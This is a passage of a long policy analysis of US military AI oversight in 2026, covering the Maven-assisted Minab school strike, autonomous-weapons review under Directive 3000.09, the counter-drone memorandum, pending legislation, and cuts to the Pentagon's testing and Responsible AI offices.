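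An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. CNN's three sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency".

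Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the White House's demand for an overwhelming attack left less time to settle the target list. Maven cut work on such lists from hours to several minutes. Some Centcom staff also relied too heavily on the software because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they believed that. The traceability and reliability principles should have prevented this misunderstanding, since they require that personnel understand a system and that the system have well-defined uses.

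Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that checks for signs that a target should be disqualified, and someone familiar with the work said the feature has caught some anomalies. If so, software can help with this problem, but nobody had asked for such a feature or made sure it existed before the war began.

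Much of what people say about AI's part in the strike is inference. Stanley confirmed that forces used Maven throughout the campaign, and the anonymous officials say that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. They do not say whether an algorithm or a planner recommended it. They also do not say that Claude handled the site, although it may have, given its reported role in preparing the first thousand targets. The original mistake was human, and similar ones happened before this technology existed. The software may still have made the mistake more dangerous by speeding the target through the process and giving staff false confidence that it had been checked. Commanders could have spent the time the software saved on more checking, but they used it to strike more targets.

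Officials have published very little about the school strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Centcom received the investigators' findings in April and that, as of early July, no one had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official responded that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would force the Pentagon to release the report.

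In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and at Lamerd, where a strike on the same day killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the finding as one of indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar criticism in March. Neither criticism depends on what the software did, because the duty to verify a target falls on the people who attack it. In reply to the mission, the White House attacked the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

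### Cuts to the civilian-harm offices

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. The Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had mistaken for a threat. They map where civilians are, estimate how many may be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, which lost about 90 per cent of their staff and now have fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Planners also chose not to involve the specialists, so even a larger team might not have seen the site. The officials Bloomberg interviewed did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

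The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) examined the wider programme, which dates from 2022. According to Stars and Stripes' (2026) summary of the findings, the Pentagon made progress until 2025, when senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth never announced a decision on them, but officials began shutting down parts of the programme anyway.

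The Pentagon also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the database could have helped to corroborate them. It also quotes a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, who called the inspector general's report a "whitewash". Just Security notes doubts about the inspector general's political independence. Both criticisms suggest the report may be too mild. A July article in The Intercept (2026) adds that the centre is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

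These cuts make the Pentagon's figures harder to trust. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official total for 2025, which is about the number of people killed in one morning by the strike on the school and leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific.

### Precision, errors and the outcome of the war

Stanley argues that the software makes attacks more precise. He said people and machines both make mistakes, but a good combination of the two can catch more errors than either would alone. The machine processes data quickly, and a person adds context and legal judgement. The theory is reasonable, and a map that shows civilians alongside targets should help a careful planner. But the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the Iran war, and both it and Palantir declined to comment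 to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Outsiders cannot test the claim without a count of wrong targets and a comparable count from an earlier war.

Greater precision also does not guarantee fewer deaths. If the software halves the share of targets that are mistakes but lets forces strike ten times as many targets, the number of mistakes rises fivefold. Supporters can answer that a faster campaign may end a war sooner, with fewer targets overall. But in Iran, American commanders were still launching strikes in July, more than four months after the first attack.

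Steckler accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes, but finds that this did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Premise 3 therefore held for the speed and scale of the strikes, but not for the strategic success they were supposed to achieve. The finding is weak evidence about a war with China, because the United States could already hit far more targets than Iran could defend, and the obstacle to success may have been political. Speed might matter more against China, as Work assumed in 2017.

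Any such advantage may be short-lived because rivals can build on the same commercial research, and this weakens premise 4. In 2017, Allen contrasted Maven with stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, on which the United States had held a near-monopoly for almost four decades.

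## Policy and legal review of autonomous weapons in the United States

Maven suggests targets but a person selects them, so the software falls outside the Pentagon's strictest review of autonomous weapons. The rules for that review are in Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any weapon, but sets out which weapons need approval from the department's top officials and what their developers must show to get it.

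### Which weapons need senior review

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mainly on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone to destroy three tanks visible on a screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends the same drone to find and destroy any tank of a given model, the drone is an autonomous weapon system.

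Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, even if software finds the possible targets and decides when to fire. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt:

- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

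The first two exemptions apply only if the weapon attacks equipment, not people, and an operator can stop it. They are reasonable, since an incoming missile leaves no time to ask for permission, but exempt weapons can still kill the wrong people. The Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003 were deployed to stop missiles, so the first exemption would probably cover a similar weapon today.

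### Two rounds of approval

All other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the officials.

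| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations have shown this, with the training and tactics that forces will use |
| Control | The weapon will finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Operators understand its limits and have clear ways to switch functions on and off |
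| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | Protections are in place, and someone is watching for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
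| Ethical principles | Plans exist for following them | The weapon's use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, so a company can build and fly a prototype before the first round of review. A faster acquisition route does not avoid the second round, because the definition of fielding covers every acquisition route.

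The two legal reviews are well timed, because lawyers see the weapon once while designers can still change it cheaply and again when there should be test results to read. The armed services carry out these reviews, and the Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate them. A modified weapon also needs a legal review, but it needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those that officials approved. For a drone whose software changes every few weeks, how officials interpret "substantially" largely determines how often it needs a new senior review.

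The directive contains no error rates. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials can therefore be stricter about a drone that searches for targets in a city than about a torpedo in the open ocean. But when under pressure to field a weapon, they can also accept more errors without changing any rule.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require a review afterwards. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

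### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "target selection" but not this phrase. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says the rule requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who studies an area and then releases drones to find their own targets there could satisfy the rule.

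A flexible phrase is useful because a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts vehicles need different amounts of supervision. But it makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to say that a weapon breaks the rule. China's opposition to lethal weapons "that lack human control" has the same weakness.

### How many weapons have gone through review

There is no public count of approvals or refusals under the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, seven years after it began. When campaigners asked a Pentagon official about this in January 2023, the official declined to comment on individual weapons.

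An absence of known reviews could have several explanations. The department may have reviewed weapons in secret. Designers may have kept an operator in charge of selecting targets, as in the hypothetical drone programme, or built weapons that qualified for an exemption. The absence could also mean that the directive worked by discouraging risky designs before anyone submitted them, or that officials categorised weapons loosely to avoid the review.

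### Rivals in the 2023 revision

The 2023 directive mentions adversaries mainly as a reason to test weapons. Weapons must work against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and a change in those countermeasures can lead to a new review by senior officials. Competition is more visible in how the Pentagon presented the revision. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) lists changes in the security environment among the reasons for the revision, along with new technology and a reorganised department. According to the Arms Control Association, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the revised directive would help the United States remain "the global leader" in both safety and fielding new systems.

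*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) presents the revision as the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the new version, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense the following month largely agreed. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and the working group. These changes turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without adding major new limits. Clearer rules can save time without removing a check, so the revision probably helped both speed and scrutiny.

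### The update ordered in 2026

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited new capabilities, what adversaries could now do, and lessons from the war with Iran, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). He expected the policy to change more often than before.

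Senator Joni Ernst, who had raised the subject, was instead concerned that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She said that policy had to grow with the budget. Ernst and Michael both wanted an update, but her argument supports more oversight, while an argument based on the threat can easily lead to less.

Michael's best point was that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk. His examples ranged from clearing mines to intercepting Chinese hypersonic missiles from space. At present, an autonomous weapon either goes to three of the department's most senior officials or needs no senior review. A lighter review for moderate risks could be sensible. But Michael is not a neutral judge of how much review is enough, because he is one of the three officials who approve weapons before development and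 his office runs the board that waives rules to speed up AI.

President Trump ordered the update in NSPM-11 on 5 June. The order gives the defence secretary 90 days to issue it and requires a review every year after that. It justifies faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but names no country and gives no example. It does not specify whether the senior review should become stricter or looser. Yearly revision would keep the rules current, but they could change between the first and second reviews of a weapon that takes three years to develop.

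Senator Gallego (2026) used competition to argue for caution. In a letter to Hegseth that month, he asked whether adversaries might manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether they might use such incidents to turn allies against hosting American forces. If they could, premise 5 is harder to satisfy, because a rival can make a weapon's mistakes more harmful.

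The deadline was 3 September, and three months later no updated directive was public. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members may know more than the public.

Other military guidance has moved towards greater autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon has not published the document, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of it. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls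 for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The doctrine does not approve any particular weapon, and a fully autonomous one would still need the senior review unless it were exempt or had a waiver.

Proposals also differ on what an update should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should come under the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The case of the school at Minab is a good reason to extend the rules to targeting software, since officials say Maven's recommended targets included the site and the senior review would not have applied. But if every planning tool counted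 as a weapon, three senior officials would have to review a lot of ordinary software. A narrower rule could cover only programs whose recommendations lead directly to strikes.

### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of systems that detect and stop drones, which changed how quickly officials must review them. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a recent surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. This threat is already present, so Hegseth had a good reason to hurry that does not depend on a claimed gap with rivals.

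Many of these weapons defend bases against drones under an operator's supervision, so they need no senior review under Directive 3000.09. The main checks on them are therefore lawyers, testers and safety officials, and the memorandum applies to their work.

Under *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, one military service may not repeat another's safety review of a counter-drone system for the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the services share the completed legal reviews. Approval to connect a system's software to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months.

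If testing points to "low or manageable risk", officials can give interim approval before the remaining documents are complete. Anyone who refuses the request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones, according to ExecutiveGov. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the request is not automatically approved, and the base must notify Hegseth's office.

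Much of this removes duplication, because whether an interceptor is lawful in itself, or safe to store and launch, rarely depends on which service owns it. Naming a person and a deadline for each approval makes it harder for a request to get lost between offices. Security officials have had more to fear from a breach than from a delay, and recording delays gives them a reason to consider both. A written refusal can also help, because the base learns what it has to fix.

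Reusing an earlier approval becomes riskier the more the new case differs from the old one. The Air Force's interceptor might have newer recognition software, for example, and the base might be next to a civilian airport. The Army's tests in open desert would then be little help in predicting whether the software would mistake light aircraft for drones, or where wreckage would fall. The memorandum tells officials to use earlier evidence for "comparable" decisions, and under pressure they may interpret that word too broadly.

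Officials must write a signed explanation for a task force whose job is to get autonomous weapons into use when they refuse approval, but not when they grant it. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Commanders are supposed to weigh that risk against the risk of using the weapon, and the comparison would be fairer if approvals also needed signed reasons.

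The ten-day limit for lawyers starts only when they have the necessary information, so they can ask for more tests first. But asking may delay the weapon, and a lawyer who knows that someone will record the delay may settle for weaker evidence. Ten days is probably plenty for a familiar jammer, but it is short for new software that chooses which aircraft to attack.

The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser, instead of a deputy general counsel assigned to the wider drone portfolio. Hegseth removed a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a review before fielding. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes, which may be purely administrative. But the task force responsible for speed now coordinates safety reviews, receives refusals and passes on legal reviews. The memorandum does not change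 the existing rules on when forces may use these weapons, or authorise anyone to break the law.

### Putting review into law

Hegseth can change such procedures by memorandum because most of them are Pentagon policy. Congress has mostly responded by asking for information, though both chambers are now considering stronger measures.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
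| 2024 defence act | A briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 | Law |
| 2025 defence act | Yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Law |
| 2026 defence act | Written notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive | Law |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | The senior review itself, with rules on human control, testing and records | Proposal |
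| House committee's 2027 text | A revised directive that also covers mission planning | Proposal |

A waiver notice under the 2026 act must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may add a classified annex. It must describe the weapon and explain why the waiver was issued and how long it should last. This partly makes up for the directive's lack of a time limit, since committees can ask why a temporary waiver is still in force. But the notice comes after the decision and goes to the committees, not the public. It also covers only formal waivers, so Congress would not be notified if officials judged a weapon to be semi-autonomous or decided that an exemption applied.

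The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 text would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive the process, because it can waive only rules that Congress has not put into law. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more concrete by listing required features. Operators must be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end an attack. The system must also have a fail-safe that allows manual control.

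These features could conflict with a main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep a drone working when jamming cuts its link to the operator. Nobody can take manual control of a drone that cannot receive orders. If the rule applies at every moment of a flight, it would exclude many of the weapons that militaries most want. If the rule only requires a drone to stop attacking when it loses contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

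The record-keeping rules may prove the most useful part. Systems would have to keep the data and logic behind each target selection. Such records might have shown whether an algorithm or a planner recommended the school at Minab as a target. A central repository would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so officials would have evidence when they weigh the risk of a weapon against the risk of delay. The repository would depend on honest reporting, but the incentives for that can be weak, as when officers praised the Shadow drone's failed pairing with helicopters. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the administration has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

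The text would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, which would give legal force in the United States to the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which this text would not do. Experts interviewed for Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* welcomed bills by Gillibrand and Senator Elissa Slotkin but warned that workarounds could weaken them. Just Security adds that military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons can also harm civilians.

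The House committee's text addresses that wider problem more directly. It would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, partly because of concern about AI that produces target lists. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called this a "big change". Software like Maven would face rules closer to those for weapons, but the Pentagon would still write those rules and could change them later.

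One argument for leaving the details to the Pentagon is that law changes slowly. Basumallik and colleagues make this point about testing AI models, where standards written into legislation can quickly become outdated and be hard to adjust. The argument is weaker here because the Senate text mostly describes what people must be able to do with a weapon and does not set technical thresholds.

Neither proposal is law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules, and in early December the two chambers had not agreed on a final defence act. If they do not pass one before this Congress ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again. Democrats would then control both chambers, and the Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by two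 senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

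## The Pentagon's testing office and its Responsible AI office

The Senate text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office test autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt, but that office lost most of its staff in 2025. Lawyers and senior officials rely on testers for much of the evidence they use to judge a weapon. The Responsible AI Division is a much smaller office, and its job is to help AI projects across the department assess and monitor their systems.

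### The law behind the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5. A letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August cites failures that led to the vote, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in tests.

The armed services run their own operational tests, so the testers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. The director of the Pentagon's testing office checks their work from outside the services and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. The office also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how well equipment survives attack and how much damage weapons do. If a report is classified, the director must also give Congress an unclassified version.

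These rules protect what the director can report, but they don't guarantee enough staff to do the investigating. This let Hegseth shrink the office without changing the law.

### The cuts of 2025 and the 2027 budget request

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, removed all but one of its most senior civilian posts and ended contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces.

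The savings figure is hard to understand, because the office spent only $348.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Hegseth may have counted savings elsewhere, but Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that the Pentagon had published no analysis to support the reorganisation. The argument about duplication is more plausible, since the services have their own test organisations. But the office exists partly because Congress did not want to rely on those organisations alone.

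| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |
| Budget | $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 | $112.4 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

The number of programmes per post is a rough measure, because some staff do administrative work. The number of programmes also fell partly for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers. In other cases, the office decided that a programme no longer needed its oversight.

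GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database. GAO found that by January 2026 the land warfare team had been cut from 19 posts to 5, while the cyber team had lost only one of its ten.

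The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In 2023 the office had planned to update its guidance on testing AI, and the loss probably made that harder.

Weapons on the middle-tier route get particularly little scrutiny. Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million in 2024 to examine more of them, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Its staff feared that the services might choose this route to avoid testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly including these programmes in the office's legal remit.

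GAO concluded that the cuts made forces more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case of this happening. That is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is less likely to find such a case, and most weapons take longer than a year to reach their users.

When Hegseth announced his wider acquisition reforms in November 2025, he said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a short version of premise 5, that the added risk is smaller than the gain. Operational testing is one of the main ways to measure operational risk, so cutting it makes the claim harder to check.

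The public can now check less too, because by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money. That would not explain why it removed reports the office had already written.

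Congress tried to protect the office in the 2026 defence act, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. The Pentagon then asked for two-thirds less than the office had received for 2026. The same request would raise total spending on research, development, test and evaluation by 63 per cent, to $343.7 billion, according to the Department of War, and the testing office would receive about 0.033 per cent of that total.

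Congress had not decided on the request by early December 2026 because it had not finished the 2027 appropriation act. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's rate of spending, so the delay may protect the office for a while.

### Why AI is harder to test

Tests are a less reliable guide to the future behaviour of software that learns from data than to that of artillery shells. After firing enough shells, a tester can usually assume that the next batch will behave much the same, provided the factory changes nothing.

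The Army might want to know whether the invented drone mistakes an ambulance for a tank in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. Testers would therefore need 299 encounters without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. For a limit of one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000.

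The first difficulty is that if engineers retrain the software a week after a test, the result applies only to the old version. Testers can run the new version on thousands of stored images overnight, which is much cheaper than firing shells again. But they can't learn from stored images how the whole drone flies or how tired operators respond to its suggestions.

A model can become less reliable as the world changes, even if nobody updates it. Systems that keep learning in the field can also get worse because of the new data they learn from. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO's 2022 warning that such systems need continuous monitoring for this reason.

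Testing a system in unfamiliar conditions requires many more trials. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and jamming switched on or off make 24 combinations. Testing each one separately to the 1 per cent standard would take almost 7,200 trials. Testers need fewer trials when results from one setting also apply to another, but they cannot list every condition soldiers will meet.

The Army has digital models of its vehicle ranges, which help because testers can run many more trials on them than on real ground and can choose the weather. But a simulated forest contains only what its programmers thought to include, which is a good reason for the law not to accept simulation alone as operational testing.

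An intelligent opponent can also make test results misleading, because a result is an average over cases the testers chose, and the enemy chooses many of the cases in war. Suppose the drone misses 1 per cent of tanks, all of them under one pattern of camouflage net. Once the enemy discovers this and covers every tank with that net, the drone will miss nearly all of them. Testers need people to play the enemy and search for such weaknesses, and they have to repeat the search as the enemy learns.

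Secrecy also makes testing harder. *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*, from the trade publication MeriTalk, describes a survey in which 37 per cent of the Pentagon's information technology leaders named difficulty validating models in classified environments as a barrier.

Testing is still worthwhile because it can show where a system is and isn't reliable. Commanders could limit the drone to the seasons and terrain in which testers have tried it, then widen its use as evidence accumulates. That works only if someone keeps testing after the first units receive the drone.

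### Testing earlier and more often

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it warns of problems. Many weapons programmes begin with unrealistic plans, and late tests expose the faults that those plans ignored. Programme managers often blame testing for the resulting delays, but the time is spent fixing faults that would have stayed in the weapon without the test.

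GAO studied how leading companies develop complicated products quickly, and made 13 recommendations in December 2025. It wants testers to help plan a programme from the start and to test each version as it is developed, with users giving feedback throughout. It also wants testers to have access to the designers' "digital twins", virtual models of a product that engineers can use to try changes before building them.

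Pentagon policy already reflects much of this for software and urgent needs, but largely not for the traditional and middle-tier routes, which account for most spending on weapons. GAO also examined documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that they had applied the practices. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had usually waited for a signed report before telling a programme what they had found, so engineers started repairs later than they could have.

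GAO recorded these responses, with completion dates as of March 2026:

| Who must act | Recommendations | Response | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary's office | 4 | Agreed with all | End of 2026 for testing policy, January 2028 for acquisition policy |
| Army | 3 | Agreed with all | End of 2027 |
| Air Force | 3 | Partly agreed with all | End of 2026 |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |

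The Navy rejected a requirement for formal agreements on how users would give feedback during testing. It plans instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning teams. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13 recommendations by 12 August.

In his November 2025 reforms, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and make testing more adaptable, which fits GAO's advice, but also to reduce oversight of testing. Involving testers from the start requires their time at a stage when they used to have little to do. The services' own testers could supply much of that time, but the director's smaller office will find it harder to see whether they do.

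### The six tenets and the 2022 plan

Responsible AI grew out of the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, issued a memorandum setting out six "tenets" for putting those principles into practice.

| Tenet | What it asks of the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Governance | Clear oversight and accountability, in each organisation and across the department |
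| Warfighter trust | Training and testing, with real-time monitoring and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and procedures for managing risk from design onwards |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the official requirements for a system |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with universities, companies and allies, and shared international norms |
| AI workforce | Recruiting and training people who understand Responsible AI |

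The tenets are more practical than the principles because they concern things offices can do, such as writing a requirement or training a tester. But they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's study of them, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan with 64 efforts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that the central AI office provides guidance while the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the work. One of the first efforts was to appoint a Responsible AI lead in each organisation. According to the plan, Responsible AI helps the Pentagon move faster because people adopt a system more readily when they trust it.

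By April 2026, almost four years later, 29 of the 64 efforts were unfinished. From 2023, the Responsible AI Division could hire ten people, but it had filled only three posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

A working council meant to help officials solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four organisations said that during the gap they had run into difficulties that cooperation might have eased. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

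The reorganisation also moved the AI office from the deputy defence secretary's supervision to that of Emil Michael in August 2025. His organisation also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Officials describe the Responsible AI Division's task as building trust through rigorous assessment and reducing regulatory barriers. Those aims can be compatible, but three people have little time to pursue either.

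Hegseth's January 2026 strategy gave Responsible AI another meaning by requiring models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. This requirement concerns the Pentagon's freedom to use a model, while the tenets mostly concern whether the model is trustworthy. Renaming the AI office has changed less. The Vanguard USA cites Marine Corps guidance that the rules on responsible use stay the same under the term "super intelligence".

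GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider enforcing older recommendations, including one to set a timetable for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. GAO had received no progress report on that recommendation by September 2025.

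### Ten projects out of 378

GAO also surveyed ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each. The projects included software to recognise targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. Most organisations had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

| Subject | Answer |
|---|---|
| Operational risk | Six teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment |
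| Requirements | Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets |
| Monitoring | Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment |
| Sharing | Six said that exchanging tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets |

The answer on risk may be a good sign, even though it sounds alarming. Every system used in war carries some risk, and a team that has found six dangers may have looked harder than one that has found none. To judge this, the public would need to know what the risks were and what the teams did about them.

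The answers on requirements and monitoring are more troubling. Engineers build to the requirements, and testers check the result against them. If the requirements leave out the tenets, later staff have little reason to apply them. A team at an early stage may reasonably not know who will monitor its system, but monitoring needs data from the system, and building in a way to collect that data is cheaper at the start than adding it later.

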